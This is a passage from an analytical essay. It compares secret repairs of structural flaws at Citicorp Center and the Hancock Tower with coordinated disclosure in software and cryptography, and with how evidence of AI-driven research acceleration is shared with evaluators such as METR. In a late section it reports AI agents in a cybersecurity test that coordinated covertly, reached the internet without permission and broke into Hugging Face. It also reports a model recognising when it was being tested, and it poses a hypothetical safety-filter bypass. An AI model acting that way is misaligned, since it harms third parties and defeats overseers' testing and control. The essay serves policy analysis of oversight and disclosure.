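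Besides its lesson about wind, Citicorp showed that a late change to a steel connection needs careful review by the engineer who understands the whole frame. ENR's reviewer sees the same weakness in the Hyatt Regency disaster in Kansas City, where two hotel walkways fell in July 1981 and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on some connections. The engineers approved the drawings in February 1979, four months after the Citicorp repair. A frank article in the engineering press that winter might have led someone in Kansas City to examine the change more closely. But this is a guess, since those engineers already had a duty to check the connection and did not.

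### The calculation and the officials

The best-documented loss is an outside check of LeMessurier's calculation. Kremer wondered in 2002 why nobody had re-evaluated such a celebrated case, and Duthinh answers that the missing data surely contributed.

The response to the May 1995 article suggests how quickly people might have begun checking the story if it had been published soon after the repair. Within six months, Engineering News-Record had reported objections from two senior engineers in LeMessurier's office and a letter from Robertson's office. These people had known things in 1978 that would have corrected the story, but it wasn't public until the article appeared, and by then they were relying on seventeen-year-old memories.

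The city's officials also escaped questions, and none of the main accounts mentions a public explanation from them. New Yorkers re-elected Mayor Koch twice before they could learn that his acting building commissioner had misled them. A public inquiry might have led the city to adopt a rule about what owners must tell the occupants of a dangerous building.

Disclosing the flaw after the repair might still have discouraged the next engineer from confessing. The profession could have reduced that risk with a confidential reporting scheme like the one American pilots already had. British structural engineers have had one since 2005, now called CROSS. Readers would easily have recognized a tower on stilts above a church, but a report could have left out that description and still taught them about the braces and bolts.

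### The John Hancock Tower

Boston had a similar secret at about the same time. The 60-story John Hancock Tower became notorious in January 1973, when a gale brought down at least 65 of its 500-pound windows during construction. The more serious problem stayed secret. Campbell (1995), the architecture critic of the *Boston Globe*, described it twenty years after its discovery.

The architect, Harry Cobb, wanted reassurance about the rest of the building, so he hired Bruno Thurlimann, a Swiss authority on tall steel frames. On March 6, 1975, Thurlimann flew from Zurich to tell the owners that the tower could fall in rare winds. Surprisingly, it would fall toward one of its narrow ends, not onto a broad side.

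The danger came from the tower's own weight, because gravity pulls a leaning building further over and so cancels part of the frame's stiffness. Thurlimann's calculations implied that each sway in the long direction would take about 16 seconds instead of 12. In a simple model, the time for one sway is inversely proportional to the square root of the stiffness, so gravity would cancel about 44 percent of the stiffness (1 − (12/16)²). A steady push would then move the tower about 1.8 times as far as it would without gravity.

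Over the next few months, crews added 1,500 tons of diagonal steel around the central core, at a cost of $5 million. The tower did not open until 1976, so its future tenants were never in danger, but people in the surrounding streets and buildings were. As at Citicorp, nobody knows whether the tower would have fallen without the repair.

The secrecy at the Hancock was more formal. According to Campbell, the owners, architects, engineers, suppliers and builders all signed a legal agreement not to talk, and he pieced the story together from people it did not bind. The windows had broken because a solder joint was too rigid to let the glass move, but while the secrecy lasted, even former Hancock executives believed the cause was the tower's sway. Investigators found that the same maker's windows had failed in the same way in other, less conspicuous buildings. The owners of those buildings needed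 the explanation, but the agreement gave those who signed it a reason not to tell them.

But some lessons got out despite the secrecy. Campbell writes that the tower had met every structural code, so the codes had to change too, "and that was done". He does not identify the codes or the changes. If he is right, engineers improved the codes without publicizing the building that had shown the need, and LeMessurier could have tried to do the same in New York.

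LeMessurier knew the Hancock well because he had designed the two 300-ton dampers that steadied it. Campbell's article appeared on March 3, 1995, a month before LeMessurier spoke to the engineers' congress in the same city.

### Giving secrecy an end date

Software researchers use coordinated disclosure to keep quietly repaired flaws from staying secret permanently. Someone who finds a flaw tells the product's maker first, then publishes after a fixed period or once a fix exists.

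The best-known example is from 2008, when the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System, which translates internet names into the numbers computers use to find one another. Criminals could have used the flaw to send people to a fake copy of their bank's website. Kaminsky told a few of the people who maintained the system, and sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters on March 31. They worked in secret until July 8, when many companies released fixes on the same day. Kaminsky then announced that the flaw existed, urged everyone to install the fixes and promised to explain the flaw at a conference on August 6.

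Some experts suspected that Kaminsky was exaggerating. He briefed two of the critics privately, and they vouched for him in public. But on July 21 another researcher guessed the flaw, and a security company where one of those two critics worked confirmed the guess by publishing a post too soon. Attack programs were circulating within days, so network operators had only about two weeks to prepare instead of the planned four.

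Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If not, it normally publishes when the 90 days are up. In 2025 the team also began announcing the affected product and the deadline about a week after it reports a flaw.

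Citicorp would have met a 90-day deadline. The bank learned of the flaw on August 2, 1978, so the deadline would have fallen on October 31, about when the welders finished.

A deadline works best when the person who sets it is independent of the maker. At Citicorp, LeMessurier found the flaw and also ran the firm that had caused it. Davenport's laboratory was the most independent party that understood the danger, and LeMessurier was sure its staff would "keep their traps shut forever" (quoted in Kremer).

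Software researchers also have a reason for secrecy that engineers usually lack, because publishing a software flaw can help an attacker. Publicizing the problem with the tower's bolts would not have made a storm more likely to strike it, so the bank had less reason than Kaminsky to hide technical details during the repair, and almost none afterward.

### HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an easy case of coordinated disclosure. HAWK, which was designed to resist future quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. It had survived two years of expert review when the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher, found an attack that halved its effective key size.

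Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies of its research with the US government and companies in the industry. On July 28 it published a full paper with a working demonstration and notified the public mailing list of NIST, which runs the competition for the standard. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Publication put nobody at risk because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything.

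Outsiders could also check the result easily. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the keys. An attack Anthropic published the same day, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, was harder to check. Claude had found the method in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was correct. LeMessurier's calculation would also have been slow to check, because a reviewer would have needed the drawings, the wind data and some weeks of work. That is a good reason to start a review early rather than skip it.

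Anthropic also raised the harder question of how researchers should react if a model found a weakness in a system people already relied on, and had to answer that question itself before the end of the year.

### Announcing a danger without its details

In December 2026, the public learned that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption already in use. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes much of the earlier rumors to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that the labs were sitting on "bombshells".

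On December 2, three US agencies confirmed that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' assurance that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, but it did not name the weak systems. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a cryptography researcher who called such a warning "quite rare".

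People had trouble reconciling the calm assurance with the urgent advice. By the next day, experts were saying they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes "increasingly dire speculation" online, including fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Some of the confusion came from unrelated papers Anthropic had also released about possible weaknesses in the newer encryption.

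The companies gave their own account on December 5 in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

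This was much better than Citibank's press release, because the companies admitted there was a problem and told people how to protect themselves. The newer standards use different mathematics, so an organization can switch to them without knowing which of the old systems is weak or why.

The December episode also supports part of LeMessurier's fear, since a vague warning did frighten people. But Johnson describes alarmed talk, not customers emptying their bank accounts. The reaction resembles the one at Three Mile Island, where people had to guess what a vague warning meant.

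When the details are withheld, outsiders cannot test the claim that there is no immediate threat, however carefully the companies word it. The companies have a commercial interest in that claim, as the bank did in its own reassurance. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) proposes that the government brief independent cryptographers and let them talk to the public, and that NIST, rather than the NSA, speak for the government. Kaminsky's experience suggests that such briefings can win over skeptics but also make a leak more likely. Briefing a few carefully chosen reviewers seems worth that risk, because the claim affects nearly everyone who uses the internet.

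The statement also includes no date for publishing what Anthropic and OpenAI found, though they plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027. Because they withheld the dates of discovery, outsiders cannot work out how long they waited before the public heard anything.

A 90-day deadline would be too short here, because many organizations will need years to switch. Even after they switch, an attacker who had copied their encrypted messages beforehand might be able to read them with the published method. The companies could instead commit to a date for outside reviewers to decide whether the details are still dangerous, and publish the decision. Citicorp would not have needed such a review, because nobody could have used the details to harm the tower once the welders had covered the last joint.

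## Evidence of AI acceleration and who holds it in confidence

A few companies hold most of the evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development, and outsiders must take much of it on trust. The fullest outside review so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive internal data, but then required them to remove from the assessment most of the evidence they had found most informative.

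### The feedback loop

AI researchers write code, run experiments and interpret the results, and AI systems can now do part of each job. If AI helps a company build a better model sooner, that model can help even more with the next one, a loop often called recursive self-improvement.

The strength of AI acceleration depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build its next generation of models, and each generation doubles the speed of its research. The generation after that would take 6 months if it required the same amount of research, but still 12 if it required twice as much.

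| Research needed for each generation, compared with the last | Months per generation | Total for four |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 32.8 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 97.5 |

In the two years a legislature might take to pass a law, two new generations of AI would appear if each needed twice as much research as the last, but four would appear if each needed the same amount. Safety researchers would also have less time to study each generation before the next replaced it. AI can speed up some of their work, but its judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing is hard to test because experts often disagree about that. In TASTE, an Anthropic test with 92 choices between two safety research proposals, human researchers agree with the answer key only an estimated 77 percent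 of the time.

Researchers disagree about which row of the table is closest to the truth. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that compounding is a reasonable default expectation, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also finds a clear acceleration, but it seems to have begun when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI's evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and progress may be slower elsewhere.

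A shortage of computing power for experiments could also weaken the feedback loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge METR's reasoning.

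### Why a doubling takes much faster researchers

If AI has doubled a company's overall rate of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of its researchers. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If growth from computing power is *c* and growth from better methods is *s*, then doubling total growth while *c* stays the same requires growth from methods to rise from *s* to 2*s* + *c*, a factor of 2 + *c*/*s*. That factor is 3 if the two sources contribute equally and 2.5 if computing power contributes half as much as methods, which is the same range Cotra gives.

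Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. In Cotra's simple model they matter equally, so progress on methods grows with the square root of labor, and tripling that progress without more experiments takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply labor by 4 to 9. The multiple needed today may be nearer 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

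A large speed-up for staff can produce only a small one for the company. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. METR's later figure for Anthropic is much higher.

### Shares of work and speed-ups of staff

One common measure of AI acceleration is the share of a company's work that AI does. It can mislead because cheap AI labor changes which jobs a company takes on, as a reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, notes. If engineers ask AI for a thousand charts that nobody would have drawn by hand, AI's share of the work rises, but the research may be no faster.

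The amount of code a company produces has a similar weakness. Kwa, a METR researcher who tried to estimate Anthropic's speed-up from its code, shows how the rest of a researcher's work limits the gain. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI cannot speed up the other half, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, which depends on how much of the non-coding work AI can speed up.

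A controlled trial can measure speed more directly. In 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers real tasks and randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. In a February update, METR (2026) reported signs that newer tools do speed programmers up, but the trial had become hard to repeat. Many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They were probably the ones AI helped most, so the results were likely to understate the speed-up. It was also hard to time people who had several AI agents working at once.

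Companies can instead ask their staff how much AI speeds up their work. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic employees of a twelvefold speed-up, close to the tenfold figure from the model. But the 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what question an earlier Anthropic survey had put to staff and how long they had spent answering. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of such a survey, criticized its small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

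### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models' ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, separately from other parts of research. They wrote eight open-ended tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. They kept the tasks secret so that no model could learn the answers in training.

The human or model taking the test describes an experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip), and reports the results. The test-taker designs the next experiment, and this repeats until the chip has been in use for 40 hours or a total of 120 hours have passed. Since every test-taker has the same coder, the scores should reflect the choice of experiments rather than programming skill.

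Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. If the model's final score was worse than the expert's, they compared how long each took to reach the model's score.

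The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to doing an expert's 40 hours of work in about 17. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes the result. Each attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, so the model might have done better with a larger budget.

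The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the expert have shown no sign of acceleration, doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

Both trends can hold because progress on a task usually slows toward the end. Suppose an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining the final 5 percent of the score. A slightly better model might reach the expert's final score in half the time, a multiplier of 2, yet end with a score only a little higher. Recent models are finding good solutions much sooner, but the quality of those solutions is improving more slowly.

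TasteVal does not measure how fast a whole laboratory works. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, but real researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving. The tasks run on one chip and give quick, clear feedback, while a developer may have to wait weeks to learn whether an idea works in a large model.

Even if the 2.3-fold efficiency gain held in a real laboratory, overall progress would rise by much less. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress on methods is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45. If choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is worth 2.3 times the computing power, progress on methods rises by a factor of 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45. If methods account for half of all progress, the total rises by about 23 percent. AI would add more by speeding up coding, which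 TasteVal deliberately excludes.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the trend continues and that it holds for real AI research.

### Internal models and released ones

Developers test new models long before releasing them, so they can see a change in the pace of progress earlier than anyone else. Outsiders can test the released models, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

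METR's assessment of Anthropic included unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. Index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

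Mowshowitz writes that the estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic added its recent internal models. With only the public models, a skeptic could still argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos was released, and otherwise kept its old pace.

The 1.9 estimate also depends on how METR analyzed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the 1.4 estimate could be misleading.

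METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. This estimate matters most for the feedback loop and is the hardest part for outsiders to check. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after counting the computing power used for experiments, which Anthropic had good reason to expand as AI produced more ideas to test.

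If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. On Tadepalli's view, the figure would be more than 1.45. The difference matters to governments because, if Tadepalli is right, limiting the computing power for experiments would slow the loop considerably.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the figure just below two. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup had plausibly passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement may have been accurate, but it sounded more certain than the private one.

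Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Why developers share the data with an intermediary

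Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might speed up the whole industry. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose each one serves.

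An intermediary can examine the data and publish a judgment without revealing the details, provided it can keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Attackers still stole a key for accessing public models from METR earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

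The intermediary also needs some independence from the developer. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data. METR still depends on developers' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason to keep them satisfied.

### The terms on which evaluators work

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

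OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, each with an agreed scope.

| Term | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Who publishes | METR | Each assessor |
| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information |
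| Control over publication | No veto | Can request delays |

In its acceleration report, METR had the right to state its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but not whether the missing evidence would persuade them.

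Two pilot assessments at OpenAI may reveal serious dangers, but neither is designed to measure how much AI is speeding up research. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company tests its models for behavior such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control.

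In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company's program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the program does not meet Altman's pledge.

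Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It has already complained that OpenAI narrowed the pilot so much that it may not reach a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The right is valuable because a report that found no danger would look more reassuring than it should if readers didn't know about those limits.

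### What to do with an alarming finding

Proposals for sharing this evidence cover who should receive it in more detail than what the recipient should do if it is alarming. In June 2025, METR suggested that developers share sensitive risk information in tiers. According to a summary on the site PulseAugur, possible recipients include government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledged that such rules might expose commercial secrets or discourage companies from looking for risks.

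A government body that receives an alarming finding could act on it directly, whereas an intermediary can only try to persuade the developer or tell someone else. METR's arrangement with Anthropic allows it to tell the public its conclusions. The Associated Press reported the doubling on the day METR published it, in a story that Scripps News carried as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

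Publishing evidence does not oblige anyone to respond to it. Shortly before METR published its report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic had already met it. Because the threshold is part of Anthropic's own policy, an outside finding does not by itself settle whether the company has crossed it.

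Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors. But Congress would need to know what to ask for, and the outsiders best able to advise it have promised Anthropic confidentiality.

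## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

An intermediary that has promised confidentiality and then finds alarming evidence is partly in LeMessurier's position on August 1, 1978. It knows of a danger that the people at risk don't know about, and it needs the cooperation of a company that would probably prefer to keep the matter private. But the quiet repair at Citicorp depended on several features of the tower and its owner that are mostly missing in the case of AI acceleration.

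| Feature | Citicorp Center | AI acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One bank owned the tower | Several developers compete, and none controls the others |
| Remedy | Steel plates over the bolted joints | Many proposals, no agreement |
| End date | Welders finished within three months | None while developers keep building new models |
| Effect of publicity on the danger | None | Could help or provoke rivals |
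| Advance notice | Wind forecasts four times a day | Indicators that experts interpret differently |
| Owner's interest | The bank wanted the tower to stand | Developers want to avoid a disaster but profit from the speed-up |

### An owner who gains from the danger

Walter Wriston backed the repair within hours of hearing about the flaw, and he didn't need any other building owner to agree. An AI developer that slows its own automated research cannot make its rivals do the same. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down in September 2026 and named AI's growing role in building new AI as his first concern. In early November, Anthropic was still telling prospective investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

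Citicorp also gained nothing from the weak joints, whereas AI developers are working toward the speed-up that creates the danger. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes companies racing to automate AI research while the people doing the work fear that progress will soon accelerate violently.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to find out much more about automated research. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so at least some people inside the companies think the companies need outside help.

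### No agreed repair and no last joint

LeMessurier had worked out how to fix the joints before he met anyone from the bank, but no government or group of developers has settled on a way to restrain automated AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest several options for governments to consider, such as limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period or preparing to pause particular computing jobs in data centers.

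The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, is at a similarly early stage. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it acknowledges that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. It wants to help the industry develop better practices but does not seek to make them compulsory. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson is still asking how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement.

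Slowing down is technically simple, since a developer can give its AI researchers fewer chips. It is harder to decide how much to slow down, for how long, and what evidence would justify speeding up again.

The repairs at Citicorp were also permanent. Once a plate covered a joint, LeMessurier could cross that joint off his chart. By contrast, a safeguard that works on one AI model may fail on the next, and a developer whose research is accelerating has less time to find out whether it does.

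### A danger that reacts to the news

The only difference that makes secrecy easier to defend for AI than for the tower is that publicity can increase the danger. Telling New Yorkers about the bolts would not have made the wind stronger. But a developer that learns how a rival sped up its research can copy the method, and Chan and colleagues warn that states that expect a rival to gain a decisive lead could take or threaten pre-emptive action.

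Publishing the details of safety tests can also make the tests less effective, because developers may train later models on the published text. Models already recognize many tests. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of a letter from the AI Security Institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra detected that it was being tested in 85 percent of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests.

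A delayed warning would be harder to arrange for AI than it was in 1978. Satellites showed Hurricane Ella days before it could have reached New York, whereas developers use their strongest models internally for months before outsiders see them. The AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* that faster research could outpace the ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards. By the time everyone agreed that the sign had appeared, there might be little time left to act.

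### The case for working quietly

The evidence for acceleration may not mean what it seems to. METR found that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, it would not have been surprising if Anthropic's true speed-up was closer to 1.3x or 3x than to 2x.

Forecasts based on such evidence are even less certain. Chan and colleagues explain that the outcome after full automation depends on a quantity called *r*, which compares the growth in research labor with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress fades if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months if nothing else slowed it. But limited data suggest that this acceleration could not happen if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow.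 An intermediary that raised the alarm on this evidence could easily be wrong, and people might then ignore its next warning.

LeMessurier's evidence was uncertain too, and an honest warning can include the uncertainty. METR gave a range with its estimate, and outsiders such as Tadepalli soon challenged its reasoning, which they could not have done if METR had kept quiet. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in the two weeks after publication, forecasters revised their dates and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems might seize control within six to twelve months, called for a pause. Many others remained skeptical. This mix of responses was reasonable given the uncertain evidence.

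A stronger argument for keeping quiet is that access depends on trust. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Suppose an intermediary expects to find one serious defect a year for ten years and can usually persuade the developer to fix half of them. If it breaks confidentiality over the first defect and loses access, it gives up four or five later repairs.

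But that calculation is an argument against breaking a promise, and an intermediary can avoid making promises it might have to break. METR secured the right to publish its main conclusions, so it could report the doubling without betraying anyone. An intermediary that could never warn anyone would do the public little good, despite its excellent access.

Mandatory reporting would further weaken the argument from trust, because developers could not respond to a warning by cutting off the data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring developers to report on automated research to officials and outside auditors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also proposes informing governments, but through confidential reports, possibly combined into industry-wide totals.

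The fear of spurring rivals is reasonable, but by late 2026 they already know that AI is doing more of the labs' research. Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development that AI does with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI estimates that its AI agents do nearly six eight-hour days of work for each researcher every working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. A general warning would add little to this. An unexpected finding, such as a way around a shortage of computing power, could spur them, so the intermediary should tell governments about it in private.

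Finally, only developers can retrain their models or change how their own AI agents work, just as nobody could reach Citicorp's joints without the bank's permission. But a developer that can fix a problem may not know it exists. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it.

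Critics also doubt that developers would use their power well. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, thinks developers are unlikely to handle the risks responsibly by default, and Mowshowitz argues that if the companies do not choose to stop, other people could stop them. Outsiders can hardly test these judgments about character and incentives. The case against leaving everything to developers does not depend on them, because even a very responsible company cannot slow its competitors.

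### A defect that takes three weeks to fix

How much these arguments matter depends on what the intermediary has found. The waiting rule from the Citicorp case compares the extra expected harm that a warning would prevent with the harm the warning would do. The numbers in the next three cases are guesses, chosen to show what changes the answer.

Suppose an intermediary discovers that the filter that stops a developer's AI model from helping with cyberattacks fails whenever a user phrases a request in a certain way. The developer can fix the filter in three weeks. While the defect stays secret, there is a 0.2 percent chance each week that somebody finds it and uses it in an attack that does $1 billion of damage. Over three weeks, the chance is 0.6 percent and the expected harm is $6 million.

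An announcement would send attackers looking for the defect. If it raised the weekly risk to 1 percent, the three-week risk would be about 3 percent. Even if likely victims could use the news to prevent a fifth of the damage, the expected harm would be about $24 million, four times as much as without an announcement. The simple form of the rule doesn't apply here because it assumes that a warning leaves the interim risk unchanged, as it did at Citicorp, where a warning could not affect the wind. With these numbers, an announcement helps only if it raises the risk by less than a quarter.

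Quiet repair is clearly right in this case, and coordinated disclosure already has a procedure for it. The answer would be different if the defect exposed particular people who could protect themselves. Hugging Face, for example, could have changed its passwords if somebody had told it that OpenAI's agents were loose. The intermediary should insist that the developer tell those people at once, even if everyone else has to wait.

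### A speed-up at one developer

Suppose the intermediary finds that AI has doubled one developer's rate of progress. The developer promises to improve its oversight but cannot say when it will finish. Assume a 0.2 percent chance each month that the faster research leads to a disaster costing $1 trillion, for example because a model gains dangerous abilities before anyone has tested safeguards against them.

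If the monthly risk stays the same, the interim risk after *n* months is 1 − 0.998^*n*. But the monthly risk may well rise. Chan and colleagues consider a tenfold acceleration of research in 18 months possible after full automation. If the monthly risk grew in proportion to the pace of research, it would then double every five and a half months. The last column of the table assumes that it doubles every six months.

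| Length of quiet work | Risk if the monthly rate stays at 0.2% | Risk if the monthly rate doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Six months | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| One year | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Two years | 4.7% | 22% |

Suppose a public warning would avert an extra 10 percent of the harm, because governments would impose safeguards sooner, but would itself do $1 billion of harm by unsettling investors and frightening people. The warning would then do more good than harm once the interim risk passed 1 percent, which would take about five months at a constant rate and four if the rate is doubling. If the disaster would cost only $100 billion, the threshold would rise to 10 percent, and a constant risk would take more than four years to reach it.

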